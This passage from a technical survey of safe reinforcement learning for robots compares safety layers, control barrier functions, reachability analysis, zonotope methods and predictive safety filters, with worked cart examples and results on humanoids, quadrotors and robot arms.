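Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a moving target, so its actions have one and three dimensions respectively. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, the agent sets two thrusts to reach a fixed target without touching the walls. In every task, crossing a boundary ends the episode.

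Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with two baselines: DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and DDPG with a penalty for coming near a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation with every width. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the 10 runs of each task. The agent with the layer also learned faster, and in the Spaceship tasks it was the only one to learn a working policy. A crash sent the spaceship to a new starting point, so agents without the layer rarely reached the target and its reward.

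The count of zero comes from evaluation episodes that alternated with training episodes, and it excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to train g. Those random episodes ended early if the object crossed a boundary. In a factory, a conservative controller would have to take over at that point, and Dalal and colleagues assume that one exists.

Later tests were less favourable. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reports that the layer did no better than a simple penalty near the constraint, although both led to far fewer violations than unmodified PPO, another standard algorithm. The layer also needed careful tuning of its safety margin. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), PPO with the layer eventually satisfied constraints about as well as two methods that started from an approximate model, but needed many more training examples.

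### Looking one step ahead

The cart that cannot brake in time would pass a one-step check. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions may have long-term effects, but restrict their claim to physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough. They set L somewhat inside the real limit to leave room for inertia.

This margin must also cover motion that continues without any action, because the formula has no term for it. With a = 0, the formula predicts no change at any speed. The cart at position 0.8 and speed 0.8 moves 0.08 in the next 0.1 time units without any action, and its strongest acceleration changes this distance by only 0.005. Training on random accelerations that average zero would give g = 0.005 in this state, so the formula would predict a position of at most 0.805, when the true position is at least 0.875.

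If L is 0.95 instead of 1, the layer starts to brake the cart at about 0.95. The cart can then stop within the remaining 0.05 only if its speed is below √0.1, or about 0.32. The Spaceship tasks used a margin of the same size, which was enough for their speeds and thrusts. A faster spacecraft or a weaker engine would need a wider margin.

Cesareo and colleagues use known equations of motion, so their prediction includes the drone's existing rotation. Their exact solver kept the roll angle within its 60° limit throughout the training path. But when the drone started far from the path, 3,069 simulated flights broke the limit, compared with 4,096 without the layer, and the largest roll was 99.9°. The solver found an action satisfying all five constraints at every step, so conflicting constraints cannot explain these failures. One possible cause is that the program puts no upper bound on torque,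 so the chosen action may require more torque than the motors can deliver.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, added the safety layer to the learning algorithm TD3 and measured the percentage of steps in violation:

| Task | Training, no layer | Training, with layer | Final policy, no layer | Final policy, with layer |
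|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 95.3 | 12.7 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 20.0 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Point robot among hazards | 12.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Car in traffic | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

In three of the six tasks, the layer made almost no difference during training, when an action-constraining method is supposed to have its main advantage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the linear approximation and the short horizon of the correction. Their safety signal also made the test harder, because it was 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, which gave the layer no warning before a violation. Dalal and colleagues used distances, which shrink gradually as an object approaches a wall.

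Zhang and colleagues' method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, corrects actions using a learned estimate of all future violations. It reduced the ant's violation rate to 0.63% and the quadrotor's to 0.17%. The method also trains the policy to avoid violations, and when they left that training out, the ant broke its speed limit on 38.87% of steps, so correcting actions over a longer horizon was not enough on its own.

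### What the logged data must contain

The network can predict the effect of an action only in states similar to those in its training data. Data with enough coverage was easy to collect in the original tests, because a ball moving at random velocities passes through most of a small box.

When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions on held-out data improved but the safety layer got worse. They concluded that the variety of the data matters more than a low prediction error. Industrial logs could therefore be poor training data, because a careful operator tries few unusual actions and stays away from the limits.

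Without suitable logs, an agent has to collect the data itself. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for simulated driving, includes a warm-up period to avoid meaningless corrections from an untrained network. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies no safety constraint during the first third of training. Neither approach provides the protection that the original method offers at the start of reinforcement learning.

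### Robots that make and break contact

All of these assumptions are harder to satisfy for a walking robot. The linear approximation can work when a foot stays on the ground or in the air throughout the step, because g can differ between those states. It fails when the action determines whether the foot touches the ground during the step.

Suppose a leg command a ranges from 0 to 1. It has no effect on the trunk up to 0.5, where the foot meets the ground, and above that it raises a safety measurement by 2(a − 0.5). The best fit of the form ga to evenly spread commands has g = 0.625. This fit predicts a rise of 0.31 at a = 0.5, where the true rise is 0, and a rise of 0.625 at a = 1, where the true rise is 1. The layer would therefore interfere with a harmless command and underestimate the effect of the most dangerous one.

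The one-step assumption fails more seriously. A robot can be certain to fall many steps before its trunk hits the ground, and a wider margin on trunk height would not detect this, because the trunk can still be high when the fall begins. Several constraints, such as limits on tilt, joint angles and foot slip, are also likely to be active at once, though a quadratic program can handle them. Data collected with random torques would mostly show the robot falling over. A working walking controller could supply better logs, but they would contain few of the risky actions the network needs to learn about.

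Zhao and colleagues compared the layer with the Unrolling Safety Layer on robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The linear approximation worked well for a drone with four action dimensions and an arm with three. On a four-legged ant with eight joint torques, it significantly increased safety costs, which they attribute to the ant's highly nonlinear dynamics. They found no steady decline in performance as robots gained degrees of freedom, so the number of joints alone does not explain the failure.

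In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) drop the linear one-step model and test on legged robots, including a humanoid. One network estimates the total future cost of an action, and another multiplies each action dimension by a factor between 0 and 1. On the humanoid, five cost-constrained and action-editing baselines accumulated 1.2 to 5.5 times as much safety cost during training as this method. A version with a single factor for all joints failed to learn the humanoid task. The method reduces violations without eliminating them, and the comparison does not include Dalal and colleagues' layer.

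These walking tasks assigned a safety cost for moving too fast, which weaker actions tend to prevent. Scaling down the action would not keep the cart safe at position 0.8 and speed 0.6. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5, multiplying it by any factor between 0 and 1 leaves the cart accelerating or coasting, but it must brake at 0.648 or harder to stay safe. Dawood and colleagues leave to future work constraints that do not depend on the size of the action.

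## Control barrier functions, from pendulums to humanoid robots

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer leaves an action unchanged until the predicted measurement crosses its limit, and by then a system with momentum may be unable to stop. A control barrier function restricts the action earlier, and more tightly as the system nears the edge of a safe region. Engineers usually derive the function from equations of motion instead of logged data. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1940s theorem about when a moving system stays inside a set.

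### The barrier condition

The method applies to systems whose motion is linear in the action:

ds/dt = f₀(s) + G(s)a.

Here f₀(s) is the rate at which the state changes when the action is zero, and the matrix G(s) gives the effect of each action dimension. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways. Most robots fit this form if the action is a force or a torque, because acceleration is proportional to force.

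The designer picks a function B(s) that is zero or positive in the states to stay in and negative in all others. This is the opposite sign from the harm function h(s), which is positive during a violation. By the chain rule, B changes at the rate

dB/dt = ∇B(s)·f₀(s) + ∇B(s)·G(s)a,

where ∇B(s) lists the slope of B in each state variable. B is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies

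∇B(s)·f₀(s) + ∇B(s)·G(s)a ≥ −αB(s)

for some constant α > 0. Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of B on the right-hand side.

B is zero at the edge of the region, so it cannot fall there. Inside the region, B may fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so it never drops below B(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state outside, the right-hand side becomes positive and B has to rise, which brings the system back. Some earlier versions of this condition required that B never fall at all. If B were the distance to the car in front, a driver could never move closer to that car, even from far away.

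### The nearest allowed action

Write w for G(s)ᵀ∇B(s) and c for −αB(s) − ∇B(s)·f₀(s). The barrier condition becomes w·a ≥ c, and the filter solves

minimise ‖a − a_nom‖² subject to w·a ≥ c,

where a_nom is the nominal action. With a single constraint, the solution of this quadratic program has the same form as the correction in Dalal and colleagues' layer. A nominal action that breaks the constraint becomes a_nom + λw, with

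λ = (c − w·a_nom) / (w·w).

The difference is that w and c come from a model, and c depends on how close the system is to the edge. Each additional barrier or motor limit adds another linear constraint, and a numerical solver then replaces the formula.

Suppose an action sets the velocity of a point directly, so dp/dt = a, and the position p must stay below 1. With B = 1 − p, the rate of change is dB/dt = −a, and the condition becomes

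a ≤ α(1 − p).

With α = 2, the point may move at up to 0.4 when p = 0.8 and up to 0.1 when p = 0.95. A policy that always proposes full speed would approach the limit more and more slowly and never cross it.

### When the action sets acceleration

In the braking example, the cart's action a changes its speed v, so dp/dt = v and dv/dt = a. With B = 1 − p, the rate of change is now dB/dt = −v, which doesn't contain the action. The condition becomes v ≤ α(1 − p), and the agent's choice of action can't affect whether it holds at that moment. In the quadratic program, w is zero, so the formula for λ divides by zero. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints in robotics have this problem, because they limit positions while motors produce forces.

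Their remedy, the exponential control barrier function, differentiates once more. Define a second function

B₁ = dB/dt + k₁B = −v + k₁(1 − p)

and apply the barrier condition to B₁ with a gain k₂. Since dB₁/dt = −a − k₁v, this gives

a ≤ −(k₁ + k₂)v + k₁k₂(1 − p).

The action now appears again. If B and B₁ both start at zero or above, neither goes negative. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers the wider family, called high-order control barrier functions.

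This derivation ignores how hard the cart can brake. At p = 0.8 and v = 0.6, gains of k₁ = k₂ = 4 give a ≤ −1.6. The cart's strongest braking is −1, so no allowed action exists, even though full braking would stop the cart in time. Gains of 10 give a ≤ 8, which permits full acceleration, and after a tenth of a time unit at full acceleration the cart can no longer stop before the limit. A gain of k₁ = 1 avoids both problems while the cart is within one unit of the limit, but it caps the speed at the remaining distance. At p = 0.8 the cap is 0.2, although the cart could safely travel at 0.63.

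A better barrier includes the braking distance. While the cart moves towards the limit, let B = 1 − p − v²/2. Then dB/dt = −v(1 + a), and the condition becomes

a ≤ −1 + αB/v.

Full braking satisfies this whenever B ≥ 0, so an allowed action always exists. In the state above, with α = 2, the bound is −0.93.

### Cheap to solve, hard to set up

The quadratic program has about as many unknowns as the action has dimensions, and its solver never lists possible actions. It can therefore be used on a simulated humanoid, whose 7¹⁷ combinations of action values are too many for a discrete mask to handle. The hard part is finding a barrier function B whose condition some available action can always satisfy.

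Ames and colleagues describe two ways to look for a barrier function. The first starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets B(s) to the smallest safety margin the system would have while performing it from state s. For the cart, this gives exactly 1 − p − v²/2. Where no formula exists, a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how the margin changes with each state variable. For a humanoid with 70 state variables, simple numerical differentiation would take 70 extra simulations at every control step.

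The second approach restricts B to polynomials and searches for suitable coefficients with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Engineers have found barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way. But the equations of motion must also be polynomials, and a general polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients in six variables and about 1.15 million in 70.

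### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, used barriers to keep an agent safe while it learned, starting from a rough model. They write the next state as

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s),

where d(s) is whatever the model gets wrong. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an error range to each of its estimates, learns d from the measured motion. The filter then requires B(s′) ≥ (1 − η)B(s) for every value of d in that range, with η between 0 and 1.

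Because motor limits can rule out every action that meets the condition, Cheng and colleagues subtract a slack variable ε from the right-hand side and penalise it with a weight of around 10¹². The program then always has a solution, and when no allowed action meets the condition, the filter picks the one that misses it by the least. If ε is zero throughout the safe set, the agent stays inside with a probability determined by the width of the error range. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only a larger set that includes unsafe states.

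A second network learns to reproduce the filter's past corrections and adds them to the policy's output, so each policy update starts from actions close to those the agent executed.

In the first test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. In the second, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep gaps of at least 2 metres while saving fuel. Its model ignored drag and predicted the other drivers poorly. With the filter, neither task had any violations during training. Without it, the standard algorithms TRPO and DDPG left the pendulum's safe region by a wide margin, and almost all of their driving trials had collisions. The filtered version of TRPO also learned faster on both tasks. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer intervened.

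Both tasks have one action dimension, a torque in the first and an acceleration in the second. The pendulum's torque limit was also a mild restriction, because by the paper's equations the motor could produce about three and a half times the torque from gravity at the edge of the safe region. Cheng and colleagues write that they assume a valid safe set from the start, and that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

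### Steering a humanoid through a few velocities

Control barrier functions have been applied to walking robots without any learning. Ames and colleagues report simulations of a two-legged robot that steps on stepping stones because two barriers keep its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another. That controller relied on a model of the whole body. Learned walking controllers made a simpler approach possible. They already turn a velocity command into joint movements, so the barrier can act on the command instead of the joints.

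The engineer replaces the robot with a reduced-order model, typically a point on the floor that moves at the commanded velocity. B is the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. As in the one-variable case, the speed towards the obstacle may not exceed α times the clearance. With α = 1 per second, a robot half a metre from a wall may approach it at up to half a metre per second.

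The real robot does not follow its commands exactly, and it needs time to slow down. Zhang and colleagues used such barriers as a baseline for their learned filter. In their tests, no run stayed safe with a gain of 3 on a system like the cart, while 94.80% to 99.95% of runs stayed safe on a walking humanoid, depending on the gain.

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the tracking error, the gap between commanded and actual motion, and built it into the filter. The robot, a Unitree G1, has 23 driven joints, but the filter adjusts only the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A generative network learned the distribution of the tracking error, given the last four states and commands, from about six minutes of walking data. At 100 Hz, the filter picks the command closest to the requested one for which the expected next value of B is at least a set fraction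 of its current value, plus a margin for the spread of the error.

SHIELD's guarantee limits the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within K steps. It requires known bounds on the variance of B and on how far B can fall below its expected value in one step. Yang and colleagues estimated the variance bound from recorded data and the one-step bound from the length of a footstep, so the guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate. Their proof for the avoidance barrier covers only a single obstacle, and it does not cover balance because it treats a fall only as a limited error in position.

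The bound also weakens quickly with time, because the method adds up the risk of successive windows. The simulations ran for 2,000 steps with windows of 10 steps, so an accepted risk of 1% per window would add up to 200%, which guarantees nothing. Violations stayed well below the target, but Yang and colleagues counted the share of time steps in violation, whereas the theorem bounds the chance of ever leaving the safe set.

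In the hardware tests, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal with an ordinary barrier filter, while with SHIELD it got past without contact. The robot also walked outdoors among pedestrians. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran for these tests. They showed that SHIELD worked with two different walking controllers, one of them the manufacturer's, without using any information about how either moves the joints.

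### Training with a filter and walking without one

An onboard filter needs accurate sensing, but a humanoid's estimate of its own position is noisy. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025) therefore runs the filter only during training in simulation. It also adds two penalties to the reward, one for proposing an action that breaks the barrier condition and one that grows with the size of the filter's correction. The policy should then learn to propose safe actions by itself.

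They compared the ingredients on a point moving among obstacles in two dimensions, with an action of two velocities. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 random test layouts in which the point reached its goal:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalties only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

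A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and did worse without it than a policy with no safety training. In tests without the filter, most of the benefit came from the penalties. Adding the filter to the penalties during training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, which is within sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The gain was larger when the motion was noisy, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented violations during training, which penalties alone cannot do.

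The humanoid policy sets targets for the 12 leg joints of a G1. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier constrains the robot's two velocities across the floor. For stairs, B is the forward distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, so the condition limits the foot's forward speed. The Jacobian matrix converts joint velocities into this speed. The paper does not explain how a correction to a floor velocity changes the 12 joint targets.

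In the hardware tests, the robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, on which a policy without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues report these tests as demonstrations, without success rates. Their theorem applies to a point whose velocity the action sets directly, with a safe controller active at every step. Under these conditions, B stays above a decaying positive value minus an error that vanishes as the time step shrinks. The theorem does not guarantee the deployed humanoid's safety, because the humanoid has joint dynamics and runs without a filter.

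### Limits on the joints themselves

A command of two or three velocities cannot stop a knee from bending too far or an arm from hitting the body. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, filter the joints directly. The unknowns in their quadratic program are the accelerations of all the joints. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q_max, the condition is

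d²q/dt² ≤ −λ dq/dt + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q),

where λ and ζ are tuning constants. This is the cart's exponential barrier with k₁ + k₂ = λ and k₁k₂ = λ²/4ζ². Similar conditions limit joint speeds and keep body parts from colliding with one another. A model of the robot's masses converts accelerations into torques, which also have limits.

On a robot arm with seven joints, the filter constrains seven accelerations. The policy had learned without safety constraints to reach for targets. When Muraccioli and colleagues changed the reference posture, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. Adding the filter prevented this. In normal operation, the filter changed the arm's path by no more than the path usually varies between repetitions.

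The second robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Here the program solves for 19 joint accelerations and the six accelerations of the trunk, which no motor drives directly. The walking policy moves only the legs and had already trained with a method that ends an episode at random when the robot breaks a limit. Solving the program and estimating outside forces takes about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available in each control cycle.

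Muraccioli and colleagues tried two definitions of the nearest action, one that minimises the change in torque and one that minimises the change in acceleration. On the real humanoid, they counted these violations per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, nearest torque | Filter, nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
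| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better version, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which clipping each torque at its limit would also have removed. Joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with one version and rose by about a quarter with the other. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, both versions eliminated every violation. The mass in the manufacturer's description of the real robot was off by more than 8 kilograms, an error Muraccioli and colleagues could only partly correct. Their estimate of external forces also lags when a foot strikes the ground.

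Their guarantee allows for such errors. If the program has a solution at every step and the error in the predicted acceleration never exceeds δ̄, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ̄/λ. The guarantee does not cover falling. In 200 simulated trials with an aggressive speed command, every run with the policy alone ended with the robot breaking a joint limit or colliding with itself, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the robot never broke a limit, but it fell in every run, after a median of about 3 seconds.

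On uneven ground the constraints sometimes conflicted and left no allowed action, with infeasibility rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The controller then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's own torques, clipped at their limits, and neither fallback keeps the guarantee. On this ground, 42 to 53% of the filtered runs ended in a fall, a few lasted the full minute, and the rest ended when the robot violated a limit.

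To prevent falls, the barrier has to account for balance, and nobody has a formula for that like the one for the cart's braking distance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses a learned barrier on a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, and the filter corrects all 12 joint-position targets. The safety margin combines the trunk's height above the ground, its tilt, and the force on any part other than the feet. The robot had to jump across a gap. A filter that only avoided failure rarely completed the jump, because staying put is safe. A second filter also steered the robot toward the far side but didn't account for what happened afterward, so it often got the robot across but left it prone to failure during landing. The full version also required the robot to remain safe after landing. Over 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, it succeeded significantly more often than either of the others.

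## Safe sets and backup plans computed from a model

When nobody can write down a control barrier function, a computer can still use a model of the machine's motion to check whether the machine can stay safe after an action. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first calculates a safe set in advance and then only checks that every possible next state falls inside it. The second predicts at each step where the proposed action and a sequence of later actions would lead, and accepts the action if the prediction respects every limit and ends in a region already known to be safe. Calculating the safe set means covering many states that the agent will never visit, while a prediction covers only those that can follow from the present state.

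### A worst-case game on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the feasible set F itself, as accurately as a grid of states allows. Like the backward search behind a shield, it treats safety as a game. The controller picks an action a, and an opponent picks a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind or a modelling error, from a stated range. V(s), the lowest achievable peak of the harm function h, must now hold against the worst disturbances. In small time steps, it satisfies

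V(s) = max( h(s), min over a of max over d of V(f(s, a, d)) ).

A program sets V = h at every grid point and applies this rule repeatedly until V stops changing. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the program estimates V there from the neighbouring points. As the time step shrinks, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, for which specialised solvers exist.

For the cart, with h = p − 1, a formula can replace the grid. Without disturbances, V = p + v²/2 − 1 while the cart moves towards the limit, which gives −0.02 at p = 0.8 and v = 0.6. An opponent who can push the cart towards the limit with an acceleration of up to 0.2 has the same effect as the worn brakes, raising V to 0.025 and making the state infeasible. The state stays feasible only if the opponent's push is at most 0.1. The assumed range of disturbances must therefore be wide enough for the guarantee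 to hold, but a wider range than necessary leaves the agent less room to learn.

The resulting filter lets the policy take any action while V is negative. When V reaches zero, the filter applies the action that lowers V fastest under the worst-case disturbance. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, note that projecting the nominal action would be enough in theory, but they prefer the safest action because it leaves more room for model error.

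### A quadrotor that began by falling

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed range of disturbances with a learned one. A Gaussian process estimates the likely range of the model's error in each state, as in Cheng and colleagues' filter, and the program then recalculates the safe set.

A disturbance range estimated from little data can be wrong, but the guarantee does not need the range to be right everywhere. For any m ≥ 0, the states with V ≤ −m form a safe set if the true disturbance stays within the assumed range along the set's edge, because the system must cross that edge to leave. Akametalu and colleagues' filter therefore measures how close the disturbance comes to the end of its range. If it comes too close, the filter makes the current level of V the new edge and keeps the system inside it. They tested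 the filter on a simulated cart that swings up a pole, with four state variables, and on a real quadrotor.

Fisac and colleagues extended the theory and reported longer quadrotor flights. Their model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and one action, thrust. A separate onboard controller kept the quadrotor level. The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while following a path that dipped to 0.1 metres.

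In one flight, the policy started with all its weights at zero, so the drone immediately dropped. The filter applied full thrust in time to stop it above the floor, and kept intervening until about 40 seconds in, when the policy first made the drone climb towards its target. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its path. The interventions slowed the learning, because the data collected during them contained little information about the policy's own commands.

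In another flight, the range of disturbances estimated from ten seconds of data was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The filter detected measurements near the end of the range and kept the drone away from the ground until a second estimate, from 20 seconds of data, corrected the error. Fisac and colleagues also pointed a fan at a drone in flight. The drone backed away from the disturbed air when the model check was on, but without the check, the same disturbance could make it hit the ground.

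### What the grid costs

With this method, the filter decides quickly because it only looks up V and the safe action in a stored table. Building the table takes longer. In Fisac and colleagues' flights, each new safe set took about 2 seconds to compute. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) cut the average computation time from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds in a simulated quadrotor task by updating the previous set instead of starting again.

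These times are for very small systems. A grid with 100 points per state variable has

- 10⁴ cells for two variables;
- 10⁸ cells for four;
- 10¹² cells for six;
- 10¹¹⁶ cells for the positions and speeds of 29 joints, which are 58 variables.

Suppose computing a safe set on a 100 × 100 grid takes 2 seconds and the time grows in proportion to the number of cells. At 100 points per variable, four variables would take five and a half hours and six would take more than six years. A humanoid with more than 40 joint angles and velocities would need a grid with more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰, even without the variables for its trunk's motion.

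Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly. They suggest splitting a system into parts that barely affect one another and analysing each separately. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out that the safety analysis in their own experiment was similarly simplified, treating the quadrotor as a point mass. A walking robot is harder to split up, because a torque at one knee moves the trunk and every limb attached to it.

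### Enclosing every possible next state

Set-based reachability does without the grid. It starts from the present state and its measurement error, and calculates a simple shape that must contain every state the system could reach under a given plan. A common choice of shape is the zonotope,

{c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ : every βᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g₁ to gₘ, called generators, are the directions in which the set extends. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram.

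For a linear model s′ = Ms + Na + w, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by the matrix M, shifts the centre by Na, and adds a few generators to cover the disturbance w. With n state variables and m generators, this takes about n²(m + 1) multiplications. Doubling both n and m therefore takes about eight times as many multiplications, whereas doubling n squares the number of cells in a grid. A nonlinear model needs extra generators to cover the error of treating it as linear, so the enclosure becomes looser as the set grows.

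Suppose the cart's sensors put it at p = 0.8 ± 0.01 and v = 0.6 ± 0.05. The zonotope has centre (0.8, 0.6) and generators (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.05). Propagating these three vectors through six steps of full braking covers every possible starting state, and gives centre (0.98, 0) and generators (0.01, 0) and (0.03, 0.05). The largest possible position is the centre's position plus the absolute value of each generator's first entry, 0.98 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 1.02. Some starting states consistent with the measurements would therefore take the cart past the limit, so the check fails.

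### From zonotopes to half-spaces

Comparing a zonotope with a single flat limit such as p ≤ 1 takes little computation, as the cart example shows. More computation is needed when the safe set is itself a zonotope. A filter would ideally represent this set as a list of half-spaces, one linear inequality for each flat face, so that it can use the set in a quadratic program or quickly check whether a reachable set fits inside it.

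Each pair of opposite faces is parallel to n − 1 of the generators, and nearly every choice of n − 1 generators can produce such a pair. A zonotope can therefore have up to

2 × m! / ((n − 1)! (m − n + 1)!)

faces. With five generators per state variable, the numbers are:

| State variables | Numbers that describe the zonotope | Half-spaces, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 20 |
| 6 | 186 | 285,012 |
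| 12 | 732 | about 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 58 | 16,878 | about 3 × 10⁶¹ |

So the calculation avoids exponential growth when predicting the motion but can still encounter it when describing the result. Checking whether a single state lies inside a zonotope avoids the problem, because a linear program can search for suitable values of β without computing the faces. Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is much harder. No known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every case, and the fast tests sometimes reject a set that fits. The designer can also restrict the safe set to n generators, which leaves only 2n faces, or 116 for the 29 joints. But this shape may fit the true safe set badly, and the filter would then block many safe actions.

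### A robot arm that can always stop

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) avoid calculating a safe set for a six-joint robot arm working near a person. They assume that the arm can stop from any state and that a stopped arm is safe, in line with an industrial safety standard. A grid over the arm's 12 positions and speeds would have 10²⁴ cells, but their method checks only one planned movement at a time.

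At each time step, the shield plans one step of the agent's intended movement followed by a complete stop. For each short interval of this plan, it bounds the space that the arm could occupy and the space that the person could reach. If the two never overlap, the arm takes the step and the shield stores the stopping manoeuvre. If they overlap, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The robot begins at rest, so it always has one available. Because the shield compares these spaces in three dimensions, extra joints add shapes to compare but no extra dimensions.

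The guarantee holds only where the two assumptions hold. A person can still walk into a stationary arm. Under the usual convention, which Krasowski and colleagues call passive safety, an unavoidable violation caused by someone else does not count against the robot. In another of Thumm and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to press the correct button, and a button could become forbidden the moment the robot touched it. A stationary robot was then no longer safe, so they left the rule about forbidden buttons out of the shield.

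Sudden stops are also undesirable, even if they prevent collisions. Each of the agent's actions lasts several shield steps, so the shield can approve the beginning of a movement and then stop it halfway. Thumm and colleagues therefore check the whole movement and a stop after it before the arm starts. If the check fails, one version tries random actions until one passes. The other projects the movement onto the longest straight path that avoids a collision. If either version fails to find a valid action, the arm gets a neutral command and the shield remains active.

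In simulations with recorded human movements, the trained agent triggered an emergency stop on 2.5% of its steps. Both versions cut this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not lower performance, and projection lowered it slightly. A cost-constrained agent that tried to limit its own interventions failed to learn a suitable policy. In the button task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to avoid interventions at the expense of the task.

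The six-joint arm also ran on real hardware, though the agent chose only three numbers, the desired change in the gripper's position. Thumm and colleagues chart the computing time per action and report that neither correction adds much time, except when random replacement keeps failing to find a valid action.

### Searching for a plan that ends somewhere safe

A predictive safety filter looks for its own way to safety instead of relying on one fixed manoeuvre. It borrows from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, apply this to whatever action the policy proposes. In its basic form, the filter solves

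minimise ‖a₀ − a_nom‖² over a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1}

subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ), every sₖ ∈ C, and s_N ∈ Ω.

Ω is a region in which some controller can keep the system safe forever. The filter carries out a₀ and solves the problem again from the next state. If the model is accurate, this new problem always has a solution, because the filter can take the remaining actions a₁ to a_{N−1} and then one action that keeps the system in Ω. The filter can use this plan if the solver runs out of time.

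Ω can be small, because the filter accepts any state from which the system can reach Ω in N steps. The filter never calculates this larger set, so it needs no table that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Instead, it has to solve an optimisation problem at run time before every action.

The horizon N determines how much the filter allows. Let Ω contain only the states in which the cart is at rest at or before p = 1. A cart moving at 0.6 needs six steps of 0.1 time units to stop. With N = 5, the filter finds no plan for this cart, even where the cart could stop in time. A longer horizon fixes this but makes the planning problem larger.

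For a humanoid with 29 joint commands and about 70 state variables, planning 50 steps ahead involves 1,450 action values and about 3,500 state values. This problem is large but far from impossible. However, the dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground, so a solver may fail to find a plan that exists, and it has only milliseconds to search. Even Muraccioli and colleagues' one-step program took about a seventh of each control cycle on a humanoid.

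The filter also depends heavily on its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from it can leave the system in a state from which no plan exists. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original problem can be solved. They demonstrated the method in numerical examples.

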